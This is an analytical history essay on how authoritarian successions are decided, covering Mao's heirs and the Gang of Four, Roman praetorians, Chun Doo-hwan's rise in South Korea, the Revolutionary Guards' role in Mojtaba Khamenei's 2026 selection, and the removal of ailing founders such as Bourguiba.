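Stalin's successors kept the party's monopoly of power and the planned economy but abandoned much of his programme. They released prisoners, gave more local leadership posts to people from the republics and put more money into food and housing. Khrushchev's denunciation of Stalin in February 1956 encouraged Hungarians to demand far more than he would allow. When they rose against Soviet control that autumn, he sent in the army.

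## Why did none of Mao's chosen heirs keep power?

Mao Zedong, who led China's Communists to victory in 1949, feared that his successors would denounce him as Khrushchev had denounced Stalin in 1956. According to *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion*, he suggested in October 1965 that military production be spread across the country, which would make it easier to rebel if a leader like Khrushchev took over in Beijing. Unlike Stalin, he also tried to choose his successor, picking in turn Liu Shaoqi, Lin Biao, Wang Hongwen and Hua Guofeng. Liu and Lin, who had reputations of their own, both fell while Mao was alive. Wang and Hua owed their rank almost entirely to him and did not keep it long after he died.

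### Liu Shaoqi and Lin Biao

Liu Shaoqi had been second in the party since the 1940s and became head of state in 1959. He had built much of the party's organisation and knew the people who ran it. By the mid-1960s Mao believed Liu and his officials were abandoning the revolution. In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign in which students and workers attacked party officials as traitors to socialism. Liu lost his posts and died in custody in 1969.

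The party officially accused Liu of leading a capitalist faction against Mao. In CCP Watch's *Joseph Torigian on Elite Transitions in the USSR and the PRC* (2023), Torigian credits the historians Frederick Teiwes and Warren Sun with showing that Liu had no competing programme. Liu had even persecuted party members harshly in a campaign just before the Cultural Revolution. If they are right, Liu fell because he lost Mao's trust, and his connections could not save him because the officials he knew obeyed Mao.

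Lin Biao was a marshal, the defence minister and one of the great commanders of the civil war. He had promoted the worship of Mao in the army. In April 1969 a party congress named him Mao's successor in the party constitution. No other heir had both a written title and a following among the generals, so Lin was the heir most likely to set off the crown-prince problem. By late 1970 Mao was attacking Lin's closest allies.

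Nobody seriously disputes that a plane carrying Lin, his wife and their son crashed in Mongolia on 13 September 1971, killing everyone on board. According to the official story, Lin had plotted to kill Mao and fled when the plot failed. The best-known evidence is the "571 Project Summary", a coup outline that came from his son's circle and that the party later published. It is reasonable evidence against the son, but it does not show that Lin approved the plan or knew about it. It is also unclear how willingly Lin boarded the plane. Torigian credits Teiwes and Sun with correcting the image of Lin as an aggressive leftist.

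Lin's generals could not give their side, because Mao and the premier, Zhou Enlai, arrested them and held them incommunicado during the investigation. Hua Guofeng, whom Mao had brought to Beijing that year, watched how Mao and Zhou did it and concluded that such an operation needed great care, a plan and the initiative.

### Wang Hongwen and Hua Guofeng

Wang Hongwen had worked at a Shanghai cotton mill and led the city's rebel workers during the Cultural Revolution. Mao liked that Wang had been a peasant, a soldier and a worker, though he had played the clarinet in a military band after the Korean War. He became a party vice-chairman in 1973, in his late thirties. When Zhou proposed ranking him above much older leaders, the Politburo fell silent until a general objected that Wang was too young.

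Wang Hongwen got on well with people and had made fewer enemies than other radicals. But he developed expensive tastes and could not stand up to Mao's wife, Jiang Qing. Mao allegedly remarked that if Wang Hongwen were in command, nobody else would eat well. The remark comes from Wang Dongxing, who later helped arrest Wang Hongwen, so it may be embellished. Wang Hongwen's ignorance of the army is better documented. In 1975 he complained that he had let a list of military promotions through because he did not know who the officers were.

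Wang Hongwen belonged to a group with Jiang Qing, the Shanghai leader Zhang Chunqiao and the propaganda chief Yao Wenyuan. Mao warned them not to form a "Gang of Four", which became their name. He also brought back Deng Xiaoping, a veteran who had lost power early in the Cultural Revolution, and by 1975 Deng was running the government. Deng tried to repair the damage from the Cultural Revolution but refused to write a history of it, and Mao decided he could not rely on Deng to defend it. In April 1976, crowds filled Tiananmen Square to mourn Zhou Enlai, who had died in January. Mao called the disturbances a counter-revolutionary rebellion and dismissed Deng from all his posts.

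Hua became acting premier in February 1976 and first vice-chairman of the party in April. He had run Mao's home province, Hunan, and belonged to neither the radicals nor the old revolutionaries. Mao considered him honest and good at uniting people, and wrote him a note: "If you take charge, my heart's at ease."

Teiwes (2024), in *Understanding Elite Politics Through Relentless Research*, writes that Hua's great weakness was having had no significant role in the revolution before 1949. Marshal Ye Jianying, the army's most influential elder, had sat on the Politburo with him since 1973 but did not understand his politics until the spring of 1976. Hua's unclear politics probably made him tolerable to both sides.

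### From Mao's death to the arrests

When Mao died on 9 September 1976, the Politburo's inner core, the Standing Committee, was left with four members, and two of them, Zhang and Wang Hongwen, belonged to the Gang. The other two were Hua and Ye. Among the Politburo members then in Beijing, Hua could count on at least six votes against the Gang's four. But the Gang could have appealed to the Central Committee, as Khrushchev did in 1957. When Wu De, the head of the Beijing party, suggested dealing with the Gang at a meeting, the vice-premier Li Xiannian asked him whether he knew how Khrushchev had come to power. Wu remembered that Zhukov had used military planes to bring Central Committee members to Moscow to support Khrushchev. Ye and another veteran, Chen Yun, went through the Central Committee's membership several times and decided that force was safer than a vote.

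As late as 22 September, Ye seems to have favoured a milder plan than Hua's. He would wait a while after the funeral, have an enlarged Politburo meeting criticise the Gang, send Zhang and others away from Beijing and leave Jiang, Mao's widow, as a figurehead. Hua thought a meeting would end in an open split and wanted to arrest all four, including Jiang.

The winners later claimed that the Gang of Four had been about to stage a coup. Torigian finds no evidence of this, though Hua may have believed it. On 21 September Zhang told a colleague in Shanghai that China would now have to rely mainly on collective leadership. Torigian adds, in Schneider (2023), *Elite CCP Power Struggles*, that the four were no longer working together. But Jiang was difficult. According to Mao's nephew, when Hua did not shake her hand at the funeral, she asked who recognised him as chairman.

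*“Smashing the Gang of Four” Revisited* argues that Hua's side usurped power by military force, while Jiang's side sought it through legitimate procedures. The charge against Hua is hard to refute, because the party's rules had the Central Committee choose the Politburo and its Standing Committee, and Hua deliberately kept the matter away from the Central Committee. But Torigian finds that the Gang had less of a plan than the claim about Jiang's side implies.

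Wang Dongxing, who had been Mao's chief bodyguard, supplied the men for the arrests. He ran the Central Guards Bureau, whose Unit 8341 protected the leadership. Ye provided the army's backing, and on 5 October he told a senior general to stay by the telephone and keep control of the army, navy and air force.

Hua authorized the arrests and provided the pretext by calling Wang Hongwen, Zhang and Yao to a Standing Committee meeting on the evening of 6 October in Huairen Hall, inside the leaders' compound. According to the 8964 Museum, Hua, Ye and Wang Dongxing got there first and read out the decision against each man as he came in. The guards took the three away, and another team arrested Jiang. She wrote to Hua that people claiming to act on his orders had detained her, and that she did not know whether this was the Central Committee's decision.

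Ye told Hua that arresting Mao's widow would have been difficult without Hua's approval as the party's first vice-chairman. Mao's choice of heir had therefore made the arrest easier. Hua offered Ye the chairmanship immediately afterwards, but the Politburo gave it to Hua.

### Why the newspapers did not help

The Gang tightly controlled the national press and broadcasting, but the people running them had no means of resisting the new leaders. Yao had written in his diary that February that he had only a pen and no iron in his hand. On the night of the arrests, the Politburo ordered a dozen officials to take over the main news organisations, and soldiers from the Beijing garrison helped seize the radio and television stations.

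*How the Guangming Daily Was Taken Over* (Sun and Sun, 2010) records the memories of Sun Zhongfan, one of the officials who took charge of that newspaper. On 7 October the new leadership called in the heads of three news organisations and kept them in separate rooms. Mo Ai, the editor of the *Guangming Daily*, read a handwritten order from Hua and said he would obey. Sun and a colleague drove back to the office in Mo's car and began checking every page before it went to the printer. The public did not yet know that the Gang of Four had been arrested, so they could not print an explanation. They filled the gaps with agency reports and articles about science. By 11 October the editors were sending them pages with no propaganda for the Gang.

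Control of the press may even have hurt the Gang. On 4 October the *Guangming Daily* warned that any revisionist chief who changed the direction Mao had set would come to a bad end. Hua took this as an attack on him and a signal for a coup. The head of Sun's team believed the article was decisive in the move on 6 October. But Hua had begun planning weeks earlier, so the article can hardly have affected more than the timing.

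Sun's team found that Mo had approved the article on 30 September, before Hua began disputing Mao's supposed last words, and that Yao had not inspired it. Sun was defending his team's fairness, but he and his colleagues took a risk by contradicting the new chairman. The propaganda department still kept Mo in isolation until December 1978.

The Gang's allies in Shanghai had a militia, and some of them wanted to fight. Ma Tianshui, one of the city's leaders, pointed out that the militia could not resist the army, and they gave up.

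### The "Two Whatevers"

Hua's claim to rule rested on Mao's choice, so he could hardly admit that Mao had made serious mistakes. Mao had dismissed Deng, condemned the mourners in Tiananmen Square and counted the Cultural Revolution as one of his two great achievements. On 7 February 1977 the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, published an editorial promising to uphold whatever Mao had decided and follow whatever he had instructed. These promises became known as the Two Whatevers.

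Many historians have described the editorial as an attempt to keep Deng out and Mao's policies in place. Teiwes and Sun (2023), in *CCP Ideology, 1976-1980*, reject both claims. The leadership had agreed on 6 January that Deng would return. Hua wanted to wait before giving him a post so that people would not say the party was overturning Mao's verdict. The phrase came near the end of the editorial, which told officials to study two documents, one of them a speech by Hua on economic construction. The phrase disappeared from the press within eleven days.

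Teiwes reports that Li Xin, the theorist most responsible for the editorial, later explained that he had to honour Mao while preparing for Deng's return, and could not say that Mao had been wrong about Deng.

Nobody could have governed by the Two Whatevers for long, because Mao had contradicted himself. Hua used Mao's criticisms of the Gang to justify the arrests, but Mao had also called the Gang a minor problem that could wait a year or more. After Mao's death, someone else had to decide which remark to follow. In the spring of 1977 Deng proposed following Mao's thought "comprehensively and accurately", a formula Hua also accepted. Teiwes and Sun observe that the leadership could use it to justify any policy. Years later Hu Deping, son of Hu Yaobang, one of the party's more liberal leaders, said the formula was no different from the Two Whatevers where Mao was concerned.

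A more direct challenge came in May 1978, in an article arguing that practice was the only test of truth. Its main author, Sun Changjiang, did not expect it to affect Hua's position. It might have passed unnoticed if Wang Dongxing, who now oversaw propaganda, had not reacted so harshly. In June, the army's newspaper published an important defence of the article's argument. Deng came to see the article as useful, but he endorsed it late.

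The issue reached the top leaders at a conference in November and December 1978. Hua had called it to discuss the economy, but veterans used it to demand justice for victims of the Cultural Revolution. On 25 November he confirmed several major rehabilitations and won great praise. That evening Yu Guangyuan, a liberal theorist disappointed that Hua had not discussed ideology, decided to raise the Two Whatevers and criticise Wang Dongxing. Others joined in, and Hua took responsibility in a self-criticism on the final day. According to Hua's son, Deng assured Hua that he was not the target. Deng left the slogan out of his closing speech.

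The slogan was now discredited, but Deng still relied on Mao's authority. In March 1979 he made Mao's thought and party leadership two of four principles that nobody could challenge. That September he had Ye declare in a speech that all the policies Mao formulated had been correct, a claim at least as sweeping as the one in Hua's editorial.

### How Deng replaced Hua

In 1981 the party officially accused Hua of promoting the Two Whatevers and obstructing the return of veteran officials, but much evidence suggests that he and Deng agreed on most policies. In April 1979, while Deng was abroad, Hua approved the special economic zones, areas open to foreign investment for which Deng later got the credit. Teiwes finds that Hua also took the first steps towards letting farming households work land under contract. In *Hua Guofeng, Deng Xiaoping, and Reversing the Verdict*, Teiwes and Sun find no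 evidence that the two men disagreed about exonerating the Tiananmen protesters of 1976, and describe Hua as the more active. Chen Yun long believed that Hua had kept him off the Politburo in 1977, and learned only in 1981 that Deng had done it.

Some of this evidence comes from the families of Hua and his friends, who had reason to restore his reputation, and most records of Standing Committee discussions are unavailable. Hua and Deng also did not agree on every policy, since Deng was warier of criticism of Mao. But the party has since quietly dropped its claims that Hua tried to block Deng's return or impose the Two Whatevers.

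Deng's main advantage was his record in the revolution. He had directed two field armies in the Huaihai campaign, one of the decisive battles of the civil war. At the army's anniversary celebration on 1 August 1977, a giant portrait of him appeared on the stage backdrop and the whole crowd stood to applaud. Staff officers mocked the leadership's notice calling this a serious political incident. Hua formally commanded the army, but many generals did not see him as their commander.

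In early 1979 Deng sent the army into Vietnam, although few other leaders favoured the war. The war went badly, but it showed that the army obeyed Deng, and he continued to gain power. Torigian told Schneider that party historians disagree about whether Hua was the main reason Deng went to war.

Deng began what Teiwes calls a quiet coup in late 1979. Torigian describes in Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* how Deng met dozens of people while Hua was overseas. Hua then lost his position in stages:

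- In February 1980 Wang Dongxing lost his vice-chairmanship, and Hu Yaobang became the party's general secretary.
- In August Deng gave a speech that many people still read as a plea for limits on personal power. Torigian argues to CCP Watch that Deng was really making the case that Mao's choice did not entitle Hua to stay.
- In September Zhao Ziyang replaced Hua as premier.
- In November Hu led the criticism of Hua at nine Politburo meetings, although he had liked working for him.
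- In June 1981 Hu took the party chairmanship and Deng took command of the military commission.

Hua may have had a chance to resist his removal. Two sources told Torigian that in June 1980 Ye asked Hua whether they should do to Deng what they had done to the Gang of Four, and that Hua refused. Teiwes, relying partly on Ye's nephew, describes Ye as distressed by Hua's removal but unable or unwilling to stop it, so Ye may not have been offering much help. Hua later said he refused because another struggle inside the party would have hurt ordinary people. His chances were also worse than in 1976, because Wang Dongxing had lost power and the generals preferred Deng.

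### What outlived Mao

The party kept its monopoly on power throughout. Neither the Gang's allies nor Hua's formed a rival party, and Hua lived quietly until his death in 2008. The new leaders put the Gang on trial in the winter of 1980–81. The court gave Jiang and Zhang suspended death sentences, Wang Hongwen life imprisonment and Yao twenty years.

Within a few years of Mao's death, his successors were undoing his programme by breaking up collective farms and inviting in foreign companies. They condemned the Cultural Revolution in 1981 but kept honouring Mao as the founder, and did not denounce him as Khrushchev had denounced Stalin.

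Parts of Mao's programme had already faded while he was alive. In 1975 he judged the Cultural Revolution 30 percent wrong. Zhang considered replacing Shanghai's wages with direct supplies of goods, but dropped the idea when he learned that it would cost several times as much. Mao's chosen heir kept power for less than five years, but a victory for the Gang might also have preserved less of Mao's programme than their slogans suggest.

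China's current leader, Xi Jinping, has not named an heir. He could have followed recent precedent and indicated one in 2017, but according to Asia Society's *Xi Jinping’s Succession Dilemma*, he had enough power to ignore that precedent. The next year, he removed the presidency's term limits. He turned 73 in June 2026, and a month later Al Majalla's *Xi Jinping and China’s deferred succession question* found no word of a successor.

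Xi's hold on power looks secure for now. *Terminal Authority* (Ajirotutu, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) found no visible sign that high-level purges had weakened his authority, and Wu expects him to begin a fourth term in late 2027 (*The Dictator's Dilemma toward the 21st Party Congress*, 2025). The political scientist Victor Shih predicts that Xi will keep a group of possible successors, who will probably wage low-level power struggles against one another (The New York Times, *In China, a forbidden question looms, who leads after Xi?*, 2025). That would make it harder for any of them to become another Lin Biao, but the eventual winner might start with as little support of his own as Hua had.

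## When do guards and security chiefs decide who rules next?

In 1953 army officers seized Beria, and in 1976 Wang Dongxing's guards arrested the Gang of Four. A few armed men inside the leaders' own compound decided both struggles. Coercive agencies (the army, police, secret police and bodyguards) have advantages over other contenders when a ruler dies. His bodyguards control who can get near him and are often the first to know that he is dead. They can hide the death while they look for a candidate, and they have weapons on the spot when the nearest regiment may be hours away. A secret-police chief also has files on the candidates and may be able to tap or cut their telephone lines.

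Most of these advantages last only until the news gets out and other troops arrive. A commander may also want to keep the news from his own men. Herodian's *History of the Roman Empire* (1961), a translation of a third-century Greek work, describes how conspirators killed the emperor Commodus at the end of AD 192, wrapped his body in bed linen and had two slaves carry it past the guards as laundry. Laetus, one of the conspirators, commanded those guards but evidently did not trust them with the news until he had a new emperor to present.

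### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue that a dangerous enemy makes seizing power less attractive, because a general who takes over inherits the ruler's enemies. They reject the usual conclusion that a serious enemy puts a ruler in danger from his own army by forcing him to strengthen it.

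Their model has a ruler and a general. The ruler picks the general and decides how much to spend on his army. The general then stays loyal or attempts a coup, and whoever is left in charge has to fight off a threat from outside the government, which can be a foreign army or a rebellion. Call the general's strength A (his competence multiplied by his resources) and the size of the threat T, and let the ruler's own defences have a strength of 1. A coup succeeds with probability A/(A + 1), and the general defeats the threat with probability A/(A + T). Supreme power is worth 1 to him, his present position is worth b, and attempting a coup costs him c. So:

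- staying loyal is worth b × A/(A + T);
- a coup is worth A/(A + 1) × A/(A + T) − c.

McMahon and Slantchev's graphs use b = 0.25 and c = 0.3. With these values, a general of strength 4 who faces a threat of size 1 gets 0.2 from loyalty and 0.34 from a coup, so he attempts a coup. Against a threat of size 4, he would win only half the time. Loyalty is then worth 0.125 and a coup 0.1, so he stays loyal.

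In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler who knows the size of the threat can always prevent a coup by limiting the army. If the threat is 1, the general stays loyal as long as the army's strength is below about 2.2. That limit lowers the ruler's chance of defeating the threat from 80 to 69 percent. The choice is harder when only the general knows the size of the threat. An army of 2.2 has only a 35 percent chance of defeating a threat of 4, but an army of 4 will turn on the ruler if the threat is really 1. They conclude that coups come from disagreement about the threat, and should be most likely after a long peace and quite unlikely during a war.

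The model deals with coups against a living ruler, but it also helps explain why an army that was loyal to him may not be loyal to his heir. If the ruler's personal defences collapse when he dies, seizing power becomes almost certain to succeed. In the example, it is then worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 to the general even against a threat of 4, while loyalty is still worth 0.125 if the next ruler treats him as well as the last one did.

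Real guards also have more than two options. Paine (2022) points out that an army can betray a ruler by standing aside while a revolt brings him down. Competent armies may be especially tempted to do this because they often survive regime change intact. After a ruler's death, guards can become kingmakers, deciding who rules without taking the highest office themselves.

### The Praetorian Guard

The Praetorian Guard protected Rome's emperors and was the largest armed force in the city. In January AD 41 some of its officers murdered the emperor Caligula, who had no designated heir. Senators met to discuss restoring the republic. The ordinary guardsmen did not want a republic, which would not need an imperial bodyguard. Some of them found Caligula's uncle Claudius hiding in the palace and carried him off to their camp.

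Claudius's family had kept him out of important posts because of his limp and stammer, so he had no army of his own. But he belonged to the ruling house, and his dead brother Germanicus had been a popular general. He promised each guardsman 15,000 sesterces, about five years' pay. The Senate had a few units of city troops, but they soon went over to him, and the senators gave in. Claudius then executed Cassius Chaerea, the officer who had led the murder. Chaerea and the other officers who killed Caligula had not planned for Claudius to succeed him, and the guardsmen who chose Claudius had no part in planning the murder.

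The Guard was less successful in 193. Commodus's successor, Pertinax, tried to restore discipline, and Herodian describes the guardsmen as the only people who disliked his government. They murdered him after less than three months. Pertinax's father-in-law, Sulpicianus, was in their camp trying to win them over when a rich senator, Didius Julianus, arrived outside and began shouting offers. According to Cassius Dio's *Roman History* (1927), Sulpicianus had reached 20,000 sesterces a man when Julianus raised the offer to 25,000 in a single bid, holding up his fingers to make sure the guardsmen understood.

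The Praetorian Guard had taken money for its support long before it sold the throne to Didius Julianus in 193. Claudius had bought its support 150 years earlier, and Marcus Aurelius had promised 20,000 sesterces a man in 161. Herodian can therefore hardly be right that the sale to Julianus was the first time the Guard became corrupt. Baumann, Kemezis and Zacharioudaki (2025) note that scholars long treated Herodian as closer to a novelist than a historian and preferred Cassius Dio. Julianus's main problem was that everyone knew he had bought the throne. People cursed him as the guards escorted him to the palace, and according to Herodian, the guards soon found he had deceived them about the money.

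Within two weeks, the troops on the Danube had proclaimed their commander, Septimius Severus, emperor. He governed a province with three legions. As he approached Rome, Julianus's supporters deserted him. The Senate condemned Julianus and sent an officer to kill him, 66 days after the auction. Severus ordered the guardsmen to assemble unarmed and swear loyalty to him. In Herodian's account, Severus's soldiers surrounded them, stripped them of their uniforms and banished them from the city. Severus filled the new Guard with men from the frontier legions.

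### How an investigator took over South Korea

General Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in 1961 and changed the constitution in 1972 so that he could stay in office indefinitely. On 26 October 1979 Kim Jae-gyu, the director of the Korean Central Intelligence Agency, shot dead Park and his chief bodyguard, Cha Ji-chul, at dinner in one of the agency's compounds in Seoul. Kim and Cha had been quarrelling over how to handle mass protests. Kim later said he had acted to restore democracy, while prosecutors accused him of wanting power for himself.

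Kim had access to the ruler, armed agents, and several hours in which hardly anyone else knew what had happened, but he had no troops. He had invited the army chief of staff, Jeong Seung-hwa, to dine in a nearby building. After the shooting he went with Jeong to army headquarters, where he pressed ministers to keep the death secret and declare martial law. Park's chief secretary, who had been at the dinner, told them who the killer was, and soldiers arrested Kim that night.

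Prime Minister Choi Kyu-hah became acting president under the constitution, and Jeong took charge of martial law. Major General Chun Doo-hwan led the investigation into Park's death. He ran the Defense Security Command, which watched the army for disloyalty. The investigation gave him authority over the KCIA, the police and the prosecutors, all of which might otherwise have checked him. It also let him treat Jeong, his superior, as a suspect, because Jeong had been close by when Park died.

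On 12 December Chun's men arrested Jeong after a gunfight at his residence. Jeong had reportedly been about to transfer Chun to a minor post. President Choi refused for hours to approve the arrest and signed only early the next morning, when Chun's side had already won. Chun belonged to a secret club of officers who held key commands around Seoul, and his agency listened in on the telephone calls of generals trying to organise resistance. Chun's friend Roh Tae-woo sent troops to the capital from a division guarding the front against North Korea.

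This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a foreign enemy keeps an army loyal, because few countries faced a more obvious threat than South Korea. McMahon and Slantchev could reply that the generals thought an attack that night was unlikely, perhaps because American troops were also there. Moving part of a front-line division suggests that they did think so, but it is hard to know what Chun believed about the threat except by inferring it from his actions.

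Chun added the KCIA to his commands in April 1980. In May he extended martial law and sent troops to the city of Gwangju, where they killed many protesters. Choi resigned in August, and an electoral college that Park had created then made Chun president. In 1996 a court convicted Chun of mutiny and treason.

### The choice of Mojtaba Khamenei

Iran's Revolutionary Guards are a separate military force, founded after the 1979 revolution to protect the new regime. They report to the supreme leader, but their commanders cannot simply take his office, because the constitution reserves it for a qualified cleric. The Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 clerics, chooses the leader. In 1989 the kingmaker was a politician, Ali Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, who told the Assembly that the dying Khomeini had whispered Ali Khamenei's name to him.

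Two detailed accounts based on anonymous insiders describe the Revolutionary Guards pushing through Mojtaba Khamenei's selection as Iran's leader in March 2026 against strong resistance. Hafezi and McDowall (2026), in *Iran's new leader, still silent, was elevated by the Revolutionary Guards*, had five Iranian sources. Fassihi (2026), in *Intrigue, Power Plays and Rivalries*, interviewed twelve people, including three members of the Guards. By Fassihi's account, Mojtaba would probably not have become leader if his father had died naturally, because his father had given advisers three possible names and Mojtaba's was not one of them.

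After the strike of 28 February, the president, the head of the judiciary and a senior cleric carried out the leader's duties together. Fassihi gives this sequence for the following week:

- **3 March.** Israel bombed the Assembly's headquarters in Qom. The members held a meeting online and gave Mojtaba the two-thirds majority he needed.
- **4 March.** State media were ready to announce the result at dawn, but Ali Larijani, head of the Supreme National Security Council, stopped them. He argued that an announcement would put the new leader's life at risk.
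- **6 March.** Israel destroyed the leader's compound in Tehran. Mojtaba was not there.
- **7 March.** President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised to Arab neighbours for Iran's attacks on them, which infuriated the Guards' generals. They pressed the Assembly to hold a final vote at once.
- **8 March.** The Assembly met online again. Couriers collected the ballots in sealed envelopes, and Mojtaba won 59 of the 88 votes.

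Larijani's concern about the danger was reasonable, but he also wanted a more moderate leader, and the delay gave his side time to try to reverse the vote. His allies argued that the vote was invalid because the constitution required members to vote in person. Two of the late leader's closest aides then told the Assembly's board that he had not wanted any relative to succeed him, and produced a written will. There was reason to suspect the will because it appeared only after Larijani's side had lost the vote, but the aides were well placed to know what the leader had wanted. Some members wanted to respect his wishes, while others replied that the constitution left the choice to them.

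Hossein Taeb, a former head of the Guards' intelligence unit, telephoned all 88 members and told them that voting for Mojtaba was a religious duty. Mojtaba received 59 votes, the minimum for a two-thirds majority, so a single defection might have mattered.

Assembly member Mohsen Heydari told state television that at least two-thirds of the members had attended, and that 85 to 90 percent of those present had backed Mojtaba. This fits Fassihi's count if between 66 and 69 members took part. But the official version is hard to reconcile with Fassihi's on how the members met. According to Iran International's *Cleric says some Assembly members not informed of meeting* (2026), Heydari described a session in Qom that members attended in person, which would have answered Larijani's objection. He also admitted that some members had not been told about it.

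It is less certain how far the Guards went beyond persuasion. A reformist former official told Hafezi and McDowall that the Guards had threatened Mojtaba's critics. Exiled media make stronger claims. Iran International, a broadcaster opposed to the regime, reported that at least eight members planned to boycott a session on 5 March because of pressure from the Guards. IranWire's *IRGC Threatened Some "Experts" to Secure Mojtaba Khamenei's Leadership* (2026) alleges that the Guards threatened members' families, which neither Fassihi nor Hafezi and McDowall report.

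Iran in March fits McMahon and Slantchev's model better than South Korea does. The Guards did not overthrow the regime while it was under attack, and Bloomberg's *Khamenei’s Son Takes Power in Iran as Trump Downplays Oil Spike* (2026) reports that they pledged full obedience to the new leader. But the war gave them their best argument for a quick vote and a defiant candidate. A foreign threat can evidently discourage guards from seizing power but still help them choose the ruler.

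### Who has governed Iran since?

By early December 2026 Mojtaba had still not appeared in public or released any audio or video. Men from the Guards have taken over the body that coordinates security policy. Mohammad Bagher Zolqadr, a hard-line general, succeeded Larijani there. Reuters' *Who is Iran's Mohsen Rezaei, the hardliner appointed to key security role?* (2026) reports that Rezaei replaced Zolqadr in August and that Zolqadr became the leader's political adviser. On 30 November Rezaei wore his Guards uniform to give CNN Iran's terms for reopening the Strait of Hormuz. He has put conservatives in charge of energy, food security and infrastructure, which Pezeshkian's civilian government used to run.

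As Stephen N R observes, these appointments could mean that the security establishment is taking over the state, or that Mojtaba is strengthening his own position through men he trusts. The Times of Israel's *IRGC generals effectively ruling Iran, sidelining ‘gravely injured’ supreme leader Mojtaba Khamenei* quotes two people whose remarks support the first reading. Sanam Vakil of Chatham House, a London research institute, thinks the generals mostly present Mojtaba with decisions they have already made. Abdolreza Davari, a politician close to Mojtaba, compares him to the director of a board whose members are the generals. Davari's remark is probably the stronger evidence, because he has no obvious reason to make his ally look weak.

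Mojtaba has gained some standing independently of the generals. In early December an influential society of seminary teachers in Qom recognised him as a marja, one of the highest authorities in Shia Islam. American officials have given inconsistent accounts of his power. Stephen N R reported in June, in *Iran's invisible leader*, that they saw him as shaping Iran's future. The CIA's director now says the Guards hold the real power, but he has not disclosed his evidence.

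Iran's enemies have an interest in making its leader, Mojtaba, look helpless. Perry (2026), in *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession*, reports Israeli officials' claim that he survived the February strike but remains badly wounded. Mahoutchi (2026), writing on behalf of an exiled opposition group, argues in *The Phantom Leadership* that nobody visible is in charge. Mojtaba was very likely hurt, since an Iranian state television presenter called him a wounded veteran in March. But his injuries do not show who makes the decisions, and the messages issued in his name could come from him in hiding or from the people around him.

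### Choosing a ruler, becoming one, or losing

A guard commander has to weigh what he could gain from power against his chance of keeping it. Suppose he values holding the highest office at 100 and having a ruler who depends on him at 60. If he has a 40 percent chance of keeping the office himself, taking it is worth 40. If he has an 80 percent chance of keeping the late ruler's son in office, backing the son is worth 48, so he does better to back the son. But if he can first arrest the other commanders, and this raises his own chance to 70 percent, taking the office is worth 70 and becomes the better choice.

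Guards are therefore likely to choose a ruler when other people would not accept a guard as ruler and when they can find a candidate who has a claim but no troops. Claudius and Mojtaba were both such candidates. The arrangement may not last, because a ruler can use his office to build other support and replace the men who chose him. Automated guards might not bargain over these things as human guards do.

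A security chief can take power himself if he brings the rest of the armed forces under control before they unite against him. Chun had a precedent, because Park had also been a general who seized power. He also left a civilian president in place while he removed his rivals one at a time. Kim Jae-gyu could not do the same, because the army could arrest him as soon as it learned that he had killed Park.

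Guards lose when a larger army rejects their choice and has time to reach the capital. The legions were always stronger than the Praetorians, but they were not always willing to fight the emperor the guards had chosen. In AD 42 the governor of Dalmatia rebelled against Claudius, the Praetorians' choice, but his soldiers abandoned him within days. Severus's soldiers did follow him against Julianus, who had no family claim and owed his throne to the men who had murdered Pertinax.

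A commander who takes the throne himself faces the same danger. In 217 Macrinus, the Praetorian commander, had Severus's son Caracalla murdered on campaign in the east, and the army there made Macrinus emperor. Fourteen months later he lost the throne to a boy of about fourteen, whose grandmother had told a legion in Syria that the boy was Caracalla's son.

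## How are ailing founders removed by their own circle?

A ruler's decline, unlike his death, does not vacate his post, and often nobody has clear authority to declare it vacant. Relatives and secretaries control who sees an ailing ruler and can pass off their own wishes as his orders. A minister who receives a letter of dismissal may not know whether the ruler or his wife decided to remove him.

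Each insider must also worry that another will act first. Suppose a minister values keeping his position at 10 and an attempt to seize power at 6, after allowing for the risk of failure. If he waits and a rival moves first, he gets nothing, so he should wait as long as he thinks the chance of that is below 40 percent. His estimate rises as the ruler declines, and also if he suspects that his rivals are making the same calculation.

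Coups against long-time rulers are rare, and insiders often prefer a weak ruler they know to a contest they might lose. For *The Motivations and Dynamics of Zimbabwe’s 2017 Military Coup*, Tendi interviewed a priest to whom Robert Mugabe had confided years earlier that he wanted to retire. The priest said that the men who begged Mugabe to stay included the two who later overthrew him.

The five founders below all gave up office, or lost it, while they were alive:

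| Founder | Age and health | Successor | Force behind the successor | Regime afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salazar, Portugal, 1968 | 79, in a coma | Marcelo Caetano, whom the president appointed | The army, which accepted him | Fell to an army revolt in 1974 |
| Ahidjo, Cameroon, 1982 | 58, reportedly exhausted | Paul Biya, his prime minister | None needed at first; loyal troops in 1984 | Same party, under a new name and a new inner circle |
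| Bourguiba, Tunisia, 1987 | At least 84, frail and erratic | Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, his prime minister | The army and the interior ministry | Fell in the revolt of 2011 |
| Mugabe, Zimbabwe, 2017 | 93, frail and forgetful | Emmerson Mnangagwa, whom he had just dismissed | Army and air force commanders | Still in power |
| Nazarbayev, Kazakhstan, 2019 | 78, with no announced illness | Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, his own choice | Police, army and Russian-led troops in 2022 | Still in power |

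Forced removals tend to follow the same order. Something frightens the insiders into acting, and their troops take control of the ruler's residence. The insiders then find a legal or medical justification, announce the change and decide what happens to the old ruler.

### Bourguiba and the doctors

Habib Bourguiba led Tunisia to independence from France in 1956 and made himself president for life in 1974. By 1987 he was naming people to posts and replacing them almost at once. That October he appointed as prime minister Ben Ali, a general who was already interior minister. Under the constitution, the prime minister would become president if Bourguiba died, resigned or became incapacitated, but Ben Ali would lose this claim if Bourguiba dismissed him.

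Ben Ali had at least two reasons to hurry. Bourguiba wanted imprisoned Islamists retried and sentenced to death. The CIA's *Tunisia* (1987), a memo written nine days after the takeover, says this probably determined the timing, because executions could have set off more violence. The Christian Science Monitor's *Relief greets unexpectedly smooth changing of the guard in Tunisia* reports that Ben Ali had apparently decided not to lead the Tunisian delegation to a summit in Jordan because he feared Bourguiba would replace him while he was away. Both could be true, and the second alone would have been enough, since Ben Ali had been in the job only five weeks.

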